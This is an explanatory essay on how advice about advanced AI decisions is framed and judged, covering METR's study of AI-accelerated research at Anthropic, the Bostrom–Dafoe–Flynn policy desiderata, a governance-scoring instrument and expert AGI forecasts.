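# Advice on Decisions about Advanced AI: How Good Choices Are Specified and Whether Decision-Makers Act on the Advice

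## What is advice about advanced AI, and whose decisions does it serve?

Advice about advanced AI is the analysis that researchers and other specialists prepare for people who must choose how to build, release or regulate artificial intelligence more capable than anything now in use. Some of it only gathers evidence, and some sets out, step by step, what a government or company should do. The field that produces it is young. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) still described the field as new and relatively neglected. By February 2026, more than 100 experts had contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it under a mandate from world leaders, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel.

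### Three decisions from 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to decide whether AI was speeding up AI research enough to cross a threshold the company had set in advance. The threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a type of safety framework, which is a developer's published policy that ties precautions to the measured capabilities of its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's automation of that research, rather than (say) faster growth in computing power, must be a plausible cause. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

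So the company needed a ratio and an explanation for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from August to October to estimate both. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and thought the true multiple could be between 1.3 and 3. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, reads the results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

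The numbers are consistent with that reading but don't establish it, because the interval includes values above and below two. METR also warned that the pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. Anthropic's test uses the fastest earlier period as its baseline, and a faster baseline would make the multiple smaller. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An adviser can therefore agree with a decision-maker about the level of risk and still dispute whether the decision-maker's own rule has been triggered.

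Legislatures had to decide whether to make such policies compulsory. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management remained voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI proposes that developers be legally required to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

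A legislator weighing that duty needed to know which indicators are informative, whether companies would disclose them without a law, and what sensitive information disclosure might reveal. The Anthropic study bears on the last two questions. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, but under an agreement that allowed the company to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, and a legislator who reads the public version has to take much of it on trust.

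The governments invited to the India AI Impact Summit, which followed meetings at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, had to decide how far to act together on risks for which the evidence was incomplete. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw pointed them towards capability thresholds and if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution once someone observes a stated capability or risk. He also put fair access to computing power and data on the agenda. The delegates therefore needed to know which harms had been documented, which were still conjecture, and who was benefiting from AI. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

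### What the terms cover

Dafoe used "advanced AI" for systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2020. He left open whether they would have the broad, human-like range that people associate with "artificial general intelligence". If the baseline stayed at 2020, the term would now include ordinary commercial products. The term is more useful if the baseline moves with the technology, so that advanced AI means systems substantially more capable than today's, whatever form they take.

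Dafoe defines AI governance as concerning "how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI systems". He adds that the subject includes both how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. The first question is descriptive and the second is normative, and a researcher can be good at one while having little to offer on the other. The Institute for Law and AI's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, uses a broader definition that includes norms, laws and processes and covers both existing and future systems.

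A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples. A company that builds a product on another company's model is not a frontier developer, however large it is. Because "frontier" describes a company's position relative to its rivals, a company can become or stop being a frontier developer within a single generation of models.

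### Five kinds of advice

An assessment of the facts reports what experts know and how well they know it. The *International AI Safety Report* is the clearest example, because it makes no specific policy recommendations. Its writers still have to judge what to cover. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of capability, and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. An official who treated the table of contents as a full list of what matters about AI would be mistaken, even if every sentence in the report were sound.

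A forecast concerns what will happen, often on the condition that something else holds. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. That range is wide enough that it is unlikely to be wrong, but too wide to settle many decisions by itself. Cotra goes much further. She writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI with cognitive abilities vastly beyond those of humans) within a year. That conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the acceleration compounds. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the coming 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it did not claim to be confident.

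In a comparison of options, the adviser sets out several courses and explains what would favour each, so the reader can accept the analysis without yet choosing. Dafoe does this for the question of where people worried about AI should put their effort. If the main danger is a single superintelligent agent that emerges quickly, he reasons, they should focus on the few groups most likely to build it, and on those groups' safety expertise and culture. If AI is instead a general-purpose technology like electricity or the steam engine, shifting wages, military power and political control in many places at once, the opportunities to reduce risk are spread across ordinary institutions, and the work needs economists and diplomats as much as computer scientists.

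A recommendation favors a particular course of action. Dafoe recommends a broad portfolio, on the ground that nobody knows which picture will prove right. OpenAI has proposed a reporting duty, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a voluntary global slowdown among frontier developers. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it. People can accept the same facts and still disagree about a recommendation, because it rests on a view of what matters as well as on evidence. It may also reflect the adviser's interests. OpenAI, for example, is one of the companies that its proposed reporting duty would bind.

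A whole plan joins many recommendations into a sequence and assigns the steps to particular actors. Dafoe's example is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which he regards as the most serious plan for the international control of nuclear weapons. By his account, it owed its existence to the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, but General Leslie Groves almost blocked it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for international control of AI written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, though he thinks writing one leaves people better prepared for whatever situation arises.

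Real documents mix these kinds, and it helps to judge each separately. OpenAI's publication contains measurements of how its researchers use AI, followed by a proposal for regulation. A legislator could believe the measurements and still reject the proposal, or could want the proposal, with an outside auditor added, because they distrust the measurements.

### Where advice sits in research

*Advanced AI Governance* divides the research into three bodies of work, and advice draws on all of them. Problem-clarifying research studies what the review calls strategic parameters, the features of the world that determine which interventions could work. Some are technical, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard it is to make safe. Others concern who will probably build it, or when and why governance can be effective. Option-identifying research maps the actors who could shape AI, the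 levers each holds, and how others might influence their use of those levers. Prescriptive research sets priorities and drafts proposals, such as licensing regimes, pauses in development, and new domestic or international institutions.

Assessments and forecasts are problem-clarifying work, while recommendations and plans are prescriptive. A comparison of options falls into more than one category, because the analyst needs a list of levers, some estimate of the parameters, and criteria for judging which result is better.

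The division helps locate disagreements. Prescriptive work always assumes some view of the problem and the options, so two proposals that seem to reflect different values may instead rest on different guesses about a parameter. For instance, researchers disagree about whether existing methods will produce advanced AI if developers only add more computing power and data. Someone who believes this will see control over computing power as a powerful way to influence AI development, while someone who expects the breakthrough to come from a new idea will doubt that controlling chips achieves much.

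The supply of research is lopsided too. The review found more organised literature on the character of the problem, especially its technical side, than on concrete proposals. By its own estimate, it covers at best about 70% of the work on many questions. If Dafoe is right that research matters mostly through the competent people and credibility it supplies to later decisions, written output may be the smaller part of its contribution.

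### Who decides, and with what powers

Dafoe's list of people who may make the important decisions includes AI researchers, activists, chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state. *Advanced AI Governance* groups key actors by organisation instead, and includes civil society and the media. Both lists include more than decision-makers in the strict sense, which are people or bodies with the authority to choose. A newspaper, for example, can influence a minister's view of a licensing law but has no authority to issue licences.

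| Decision-maker | What it can do | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership of a frontier developer | Start, delay or stop training; choose when and to whom to release a model; add safeguards; open its records to outsiders | Competition, investors, and whatever law applies |
| Suppliers of chips and cloud computing | Sell, ration or refuse the computing power that training requires | Contracts, trade controls, lost revenue |
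| Legislature | Create binding duties and penalties; fund and empower agencies | Slow procedure; limited reach beyond its borders |
| Government agency | Write detailed rules; demand information; investigate and enforce | The powers and budget that the legislature grants |
| Head of government | Set priorities; direct agencies; negotiate with other states | The need, in most systems, for legislative consent to new law and spending |
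| Standard-setting organisation | Define tests and procedures that companies adopt and laws can cite | No binding force until a law or contract supplies it |
| International organisation or summit | Pool evidence; agree on common commitments; prepare treaties | The consent of member states, which usually do the enforcing |

Companies' decisions can take effect soonest. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not need new legislation to do this. They also control much of the evidence that everyone else in the table relies on. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but still declined a small number of its requests for data.

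For some harms there may be no single person to advise. Dafoe calls these structural risks and gives the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl and new forms of offensive warfare, though no one inventor or manufacturer was clearly at fault. If AI weakens workers' bargaining power or destabilizes nuclear deterrence in the same way, good advice to one company will not be enough, and the adviser must also consider how several of these bodies affect one another.

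### How quickly capabilities rose in 2025 and 2026

All of these decision-makers have to choose while AI capabilities are changing quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that at the start of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on its own research work rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The pace of improvement at Anthropic has also nearly doubled.

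The coding figure probably overstates the speed of change. It resembles METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If difficulty follows the same pattern for the coding tasks in the *International AI Safety Report*, the tripling during 2025 took place in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

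OpenAI's results are more persuasive because they come from real work, but they are self-reported and vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that influential forecasts greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in practice. He argues that OpenAI's internal task horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His point about the forecasts and how capable AI is seems fair, but agents still improved, with success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

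AI models have gained little in some areas, according to the newest results, from November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. There is no such check for choosing a promising research direction, or for most of what a legislature or a summit has to decide.

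Advisers have a practical difficulty because findings go out of date while people are still citing them. The half-hour coding figure appeared in February. By October, the company with the most detailed public data was reporting on tasks several times as long, at a lower standard of reliability. An official who had put the February figure in a briefing would have had to explain why the two didn't match.

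## What makes a decision about advanced AI a good one?

The outcome of a decision depends on luck and on facts that nobody could have known, as well as on the quality of the choice. An official who relied on the half-hour coding figure in February did not choose badly just because newer figures had overtaken it by October. Yet people often judge decisions by how they turned out. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of a company that rates a hiring decision by whether the new employee performs well, without asking whether anyone made the choice thoughtfully or fairly.

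Suppose a frontier developer's testers cannot rule out that a new model would help a novice build a biological weapon. The leadership holds the model back for a month to add safeguards. During that month, a rival wins over the developer's largest customers, and better tests then show that the model never had the dangerous ability. The delay lost the company money and prevented no harm, but the decision was still sound. Given the evidence the company had at the time, a month's revenue was a reasonable price for avoiding a disaster that might have happened.

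A bad decision can also turn out well by luck. The Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* describes a driver who goes a year without car insurance, has no accident and gets no ticket. A developer that skipped its safety tests and had no problems would have been similarly lucky, and would probably skip them again. An article in Amstat News (2026), a magazine for statisticians, recommends auditing good outcomes as carefully as bad ones because success encourages people to repeat a shaky process.

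Good decisions pay off on average, but that is less reassuring when a government will decide only once whether to allow a new kind of AI system. A single result is weak evidence of the quality of the choice, so an adviser has to look at how the decision-maker chose. McCombs School of Business' *Strategic Decision Making* lists six things to check: whether the decision-maker framed the problem correctly, had realistic alternatives, used reliable information, was clear about values and trade-offs, reasoned soundly, and committed to acting on the result.

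The item about values causes the most trouble. It requires people to know what they want and what they would give up for it, but two people who know this can still rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. In an invented example, a fast route to superintelligence takes fifteen years and carries a 5% risk of killing everyone, while a slow route takes eighty years and carries a 1% risk. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might choose the fast route, since most of them will die before the slow one delivers medicines that could have saved them. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live would probably choose the slow one. Neither is mistaken about the facts, and better forecasts wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

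### The vector field approach

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change a person's policy views, whatever those views are now. An adviser could instead argue that one of these two people has the wrong values, or assume a set of values and work out what follows from it, perhaps repeating the exercise with other sets.

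The reasoning starts with X, the emphasis someone thinks governments should give to a goal under present conditions. The analyst then identifies Y, the special circumstances relevant to the goal that superintelligence would bring. The result is f_Y(X), the emphasis the same person should give to the goal once Y holds. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and the arrow shows how far and in which direction the new circumstances should move it.

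In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount. If emphasis on economic equality is measured from 0 to 10, a libertarian might score 2 and a social democrat 7. If Y justifies adding 1, they move to 3 and 8. Both then have a reason to change their policy, though they remain as far apart as before. f can also be more complicated, because Y might change which kinds of inequality matter and therefore what a person means by equality.

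The method depends on a pattern in how Y affects different ideologies. If Y pushed the libertarian up by 1, the social democrat down by 3 and a religious conservative towards some other goal, with nothing connecting the three, f would be only a lookup table with a separate entry for every ideology. The analyst would have to work out each entry from scratch, which is the work the method was meant to save. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the paper, takes this condition to mean only that facts matter separately from values. A commenter there replied that the facts must also matter in a shared way. If one person thinks about material consumption and another about dignity and relationships, the same fact may have almost unrelated consequences for them. The commenter is right, and I don't expect every policy question to meet this condition, so an analyst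 has to check each one.

Bostrom and colleagues add a condition they call universalizability, which excludes advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. The general rule "put greater emphasis on attacking each other" fails this condition, even if superintelligence would give each of two countries a stronger reason to attack the other. The condition also excludes advice to cut safety tests to win a race, because a developer might be tempted to do that but would not want its rivals to do the same.

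The paper assumes without argument that superintelligence will arrive this century, which is a stronger assumption than that advanced AI will arrive. A decision-maker who thinks superintelligence this century is possible but not certain must still decide how much of the shift to make now, while the probabilities are uncertain.

### Twelve desiderata

Bostrom and colleagues derive twelve desiderata from these special circumstances. Desiderata are properties a good policy should have, other things being equal. They sort the twelve into four groups.

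The efficiency group concerns the total benefit available, before anyone divides it. *Expeditious progress* means that policy should probably lead eventually to safe superintelligence, and should deliver useful products soon enough for people now alive to enjoy them. This matters more than usual because the possible gains are so large, and may include much longer lives. *AI safety* means that developers have techniques to make AI behave as intended, at an acceptable cost, and work in conditions that encourage them to use those techniques. *Conditional stabilization* applies only if a failure to cooperate would otherwise end in catastrophe, for instance because someone has invented a weapon that is cheap to build and could destroy humanity. Someone must then be able to intervene, perhaps through intensive global surveillance or by creating a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making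 body at the top. *Non-turbulence* means avoiding losses from chaos and conflict. International rules usually take years or decades to write, and events could move much faster.

Under allocation, *universal benefit* rests on fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so she should receive a share of the benefits if it goes well. *Epsilon-magnanimity* is named after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small positive number. In a vastly richer world, a tiny fraction of resources could satisfy many modest goals, such as a basic income for everyone or better treatment of animals, so it matters most that the fraction isn't zero. *Continuity* means preventing unnecessarily large changes in who holds wealth and power, including greater concentration and a reshuffling in which current positions no longer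 predict future ones.

The population group deals with digital minds, which might deserve moral consideration. *Mind crime prevention* means avoiding the mistreatment of sentient digital minds. Policymakers could easily overlook such mistreatment because the victims would be unfamiliar, would have no faces or voices, and might suffer from things that don't hurt an animal. There could also be a great many of them, and developers might create them by accident, since training often produces large numbers of temporary agents.

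*Population policy* is needed because software can copy itself. Many governments support children whose parents can't, but they couldn't keep doing so if a parent could create a million children in an afternoon. If digital minds could vote, a democracy would have to deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

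The process group concerns how people make the decisions. One desideratum is *first-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding*, because customary assumptions may stop holding and a leader who can't follow a technical argument can't judge between experts who disagree. *Speed and decisiveness* means being able to act, and to carry out decisions worldwide, as fast as events require. Slowing the technology down so that ordinary procedures can keep up would also satisfy it. *Adaptability* means that laws and norms can change to fit new circumstances. For example, many transactions are acceptable only because both sides consented, but consent would mean little if an AI system could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser.

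### Two readers who disagree about equality

Consider an egalitarian who regards economic equality as a central aim of government, and a libertarian who thinks the state should relieve extreme poverty and do little else. Four of the special circumstances bear on their disagreement:

- If AI replaces most human labour, more income will go to the owners of capital, and capital income is already more unequally distributed than wages.
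- The economy may grow so much that a generous minimum income becomes cheap.
- Everyone bears some of the risk, including people who never agreed to it.
- Nobody yet knows who will end up rich or powerful.

The second circumstance concerns what the world can afford. An income of $40,000 a year for each of 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion. World output in 2017 was roughly $81 trillion at market exchange rates, so the policy was impossible. For it to cost 5% of output, the world economy would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's view that after human-level machine intelligence, the economy might double in a year or even a month.

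The libertarian probably objects to redistribution because it takes a large share of what people earn, discourages work, and compels some people to pay for others. The first objection is weaker if only 5% of output is redistributed, and once machines do most of the work there is much less work to discourage. The objection to compulsion still applies, but many libertarians already believe that a person who endangers others owes them compensation, and the developers of superintelligence endanger everyone. Someone who doesn't know whether they will win or lose also has a selfish reason to want insurance, because most people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer. The libertarian's f_Y(X) therefore includes a much more generous minimum than X did.

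A libertarian who gives no weight to other people's poverty will resist the argument from cheapness, because growth makes a weak concern easier to satisfy but changes nothing for someone who has no concern. That leaves only the arguments from compensation and insurance.

Two egalitarians who now put the same emphasis on equality could move in opposite directions as AI advances, depending on why they value it. If they value equality because poverty harms people, they might reasonably give it less emphasis in a world where everyone has $40,000 and excellent healthcare, since that world has mostly achieved their goal. If they object to inequality because it lets the rich dominate everyone else, they should give it far more emphasis. Automated surveillance and security would let a regime stay in power without much public support, and ownership of the leading AI system could give a single group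 control of almost everything.

That is awkward if "emphasis on equality" is a single number. Bostrom and colleagues can deal with it by letting f change the concept, splitting equality into a guaranteed minimum income and a guaranteed minimum of power over one's own life. The egalitarian and the libertarian can then both support the two minimums, for different reasons. They will still disagree about everything above them, including how much wealth one owner may keep. A legislator who needs votes from both sides would find the partial agreement useful.

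### Where the desiderata run out

Bostrom and colleagues say that their list may be incomplete, and that a good proposal would also have to reflect values particular to its supporters. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* calls the paper careful and reasonable but says it is unclear what share of the important desiderata Bostrom and colleagues thought they had found. A policy could therefore satisfy all twelve desiderata and still fail on something missing from the list.

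The desiderata also conflict. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, and the paper doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Conditional stabilization may require an organisation powerful enough to control the whole world, which is the kind of concentration of power that continuity is supposed to prevent. The same reader thought global surveillance "seems terrible on the face of it" and wondered whether there were less drastic options. Letting a government change its constitution quickly helps it respond to a crisis, but also makes it easier for a leader to abolish elections.

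Continuity is less neutral than the other items. If superintelligence reshuffled wealth at random, people who are poor now would gain on average and today's elites would lose. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that people who favour redistribution on principle usually want to narrow the gap, not to have a few of the poor swap places with the rich. That seems true, but it gives poor people who care only about their own interests no reason to prefer continuity.

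Even if the conflicts were resolved, abstract properties wouldn't be enough to choose a policy. For example, a supporter of the voluntary slowdown that Amodei proposed could say that it leaves more time for safety work and lets slow institutions keep up. An opponent could say that it delays benefits, and that a voluntary agreement can't stabilize anything if one developer ignores it. Both would be applying the list correctly. To settle their disagreement, they would need estimates of how much a month's delay would improve safety and how many developers would comply. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to later work and expect them to vary with the powers and constraints of whoever carries them out. People who write whole plans for the transition to advanced AI have to develop such proposals themselves.

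The list is still useful for finding omissions. For example, OpenAI's proposed reporting duty would improve technical understanding and perhaps safety, but it wouldn't help share the benefits. That needn't count against the duty, because one law can't do everything. But a legislator who cares about universal benefit would know they also need another policy.

### Starting from a political theory

Allen, Hubbard and colleagues begin *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024) by stating their values. They regard the choice of a normative framework as the first and most important question in governing AI, and observe that governments already make this choice, usually by extending their existing framework. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to reflect socialist core values, while the United States combines protection of rights with national security and economic competitiveness. Allen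 and colleagues argue that privacy, accountability and transparency are not enough by themselves, because these goals protect individuals but do not define what a society should aim for.

Their alternative is power-sharing liberalism, a theory developed by the political philosopher Danielle Allen. It has four propositions: technology ought to advance human flourishing; flourishing requires autonomy, which includes freedom from interference and a share in governing one's community; autonomy requires democratic values; and autonomy also requires an economy that gives people power as well as income.

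These commitments settle questions that the vector field approach leaves open. A guaranteed income could make people comfortable while leaving them with no economic role. Allen and colleagues want technology to expand what people can do and keep them in productive work, because they think participation in the economy brings both prosperity and power. They would therefore consider the $40,000 minimum inadequate if it replaced work.

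The two papers also differ over political participation. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that citizens' input might lose its practical value if a superintelligent system understood their interests better than they did, and that people might even come to see wanting a say as quaint. On Allen's theory, having a say is part of a good life, so government by a perfectly wise machine would fall short however good its decisions were.

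The drawback of these clearer answers is that people who reject the theory have little reason to accept the advice. Allen and colleagues concede that the proposition about democracy is problematic for non-democratic societies, whose cooperation any global agreement would need. Similarly, a libertarian who thinks governments shouldn't steer the economy will reject the fourth proposition.

Allen and colleagues go on to set out six tasks for government:

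- blocking and mitigating harm;
- keeping human control over new capabilities as they emerge;
- stopping bad actors;
- steering technology towards public goods;
- building skills;
- strengthening democracy's capacity to steer.

They also argue that the choice between addressing present harms, such as biased software, and preventing future catastrophes is an organisational problem, not a philosophical one. Existing agencies can handle present harms, and a new agency or task force can monitor emerging capabilities.

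This settles who does the work but leaves open how much money each agency gets and what happens when a measure reduces one risk and increases another. A law requiring developers to monitor users closely might stop somebody from building a weapon but invade everyone else's privacy. The division of the budget also depends on how likely the risks are. Allen and colleagues associate extreme risks with distant and unlikely events, and a reader who thinks them more likely would give the new agency more money.

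### Scoring proposals and leaving the weights open

An analyst can also describe what each proposal emphasises and let readers apply their own values. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built software that scores the text of an AI policy from 0 to 100 on each of five attributes: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. It gives no overall score, so users must decide which attributes matter most. The scores measure how closely the text matches each attribute, not whether the policy would work.

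The team chose the five attributes from a list of ten in its own earlier research, leaving out labour and copyright, among others, to keep the project manageable. It then divided the attributes into 31 weighted lines. In safety and security, for instance, testing requirements carry 25% of the weight and whistleblower protections 10%. Twenty-four experts commented in interviews of about half an hour, but they found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise. The team set the weights itself, guided by the interviews and by an analysis of the topics in 91 model policies, mostly American laws, bills and executive orders.

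To score a policy, the software splits it into overlapping passages of 200 words. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, processes every passage and every line of the rubric. The software finds the passage that best matches each line and then takes a weighted average:

attribute score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the best match for a line and w is the line's weight. Changing the weights can change which of two bills ranks higher. On civil and human rights, Utah's AI policy act scores 60.5 and Texas's 58.9. If a user weights privacy and bias equally and ignores everything else, Texas scores higher, 59.0 to 57.2. Users can change the weights in the published code.

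A high score shows only that a bill addresses a topic, so a bill that abolished whistleblower protections could score as well as one that created them. One expert also pointed out that a rubric with many items might encourage over-intervention, because bills with more kinds of provisions will tend to score higher.

Carvão and colleagues first tested the instrument on the 91 model policies. For 73 of them, the highest score was on the attribute the team had assigned the policy to. This is weak evidence, since the same policies had helped shape the rubrics. The team then used the instrument on 883 documents from AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI policies, and compared the results with those of two commercial language models. All three methods assigned similar numbers of documents, though not necessarily the same ones, to antitrust, industrial policy, and civil and human rights.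 They divided the rest differently between safety and national security.

Distinguishing safety from national security was already a problem in the original set. The 20 policies that the team had classed under safety and security scored higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3). The team sees this as real overlap because both rubrics cover cybersecurity, and some of it surely is. But the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, scores 41.2 on antitrust and 40.7 on national security, so a score of about 40 may indicate little more than that the text is a law.

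Carvão and colleagues say that many policymakers and analysts have begun using commercial AI models to interpret and score AI legislation. The researchers gave six of these models the same rubric and a prompt like one an analyst might write. The table shows the models' scores for the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among large online platforms.

| Scorer | Antitrust | Industrial policy | National security | Civil and human rights | Safety and security |
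|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's instrument | 50.3 | 39.2 | 42.8 | 46.0 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 29.0 | 28.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 53.8 | 25.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 0 | 3.8 | 60.3 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 77.5 | 0 | 0 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 45.0 | 11.3 |

Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models concentrate on a policy's main theme and miss its secondary provisions. They recommend such models for exploration, and an instrument like their own for formal scoring. The models' scores are more concentrated, but that doesn't show they are worse. The prompt told the models to give 0 to a topic that a bill doesn't address, whereas the instrument gives about 40 to topics that a law barely touches, so the two scales mean different things. The prompt also held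 only 35,000 characters of each bill, so the models may have missed provisions late in a long law. Most importantly, the team compared the models with its own instrument and not with human experts' scores, so the comparison can't show which of the two is more accurate.

The disagreement among the commercial models is better evidence of a problem, because they all used the same scale and prompt. They agreed on the main attribute of each policy but often differed on the others. For the AI provisions of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, an American defence law, their safety and security scores ranged from 19 for Grok to 55 for Gemini. Two legislative aides who asked different models about the same bill could give their employers different accounts of how much it does for safety. Using the public prototype of the team's tool wouldn't avoid this problem, because the prototype also relies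 on commercial language models for its scoring.

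## How can an analyst recommend a choice when experts disagree about the future?

Two legislators who give the same weight to safety, rights and competition could still vote differently on a bill if one expects AI to outperform most professionals within a few years and the other doesn't expect that before mid-century. Each could find well-informed people who agree.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Its demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least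 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The panelists first estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 under the same assumption. The median superforecaster answers were 80% and 2047. The experts' 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of AGI by the median year gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. This figure is rough because the two median answers may come from different people.

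The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An official who consulted only one panelist would therefore miss much of the variation, even if that panelist was candid about their own uncertainty.

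The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower event that would come earlier, the arrival of an "Automated Coder." This is an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that the length of coding task AI can handle was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo, who had been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also moved his date because he cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one.

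Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project added a simpler model based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's coding. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that

months to Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) ÷ (U_now − 1)]

where D is the doubling time in months, U_now is uplift today and U_AC is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's estimates are 5 months, 2 and 20, which give 21 months. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4, and their surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months. With those figures the answer is 9 months. If uplift today is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest plausible value, the answer is 44 months. Two people can accept the same model and still be almost three years apart.

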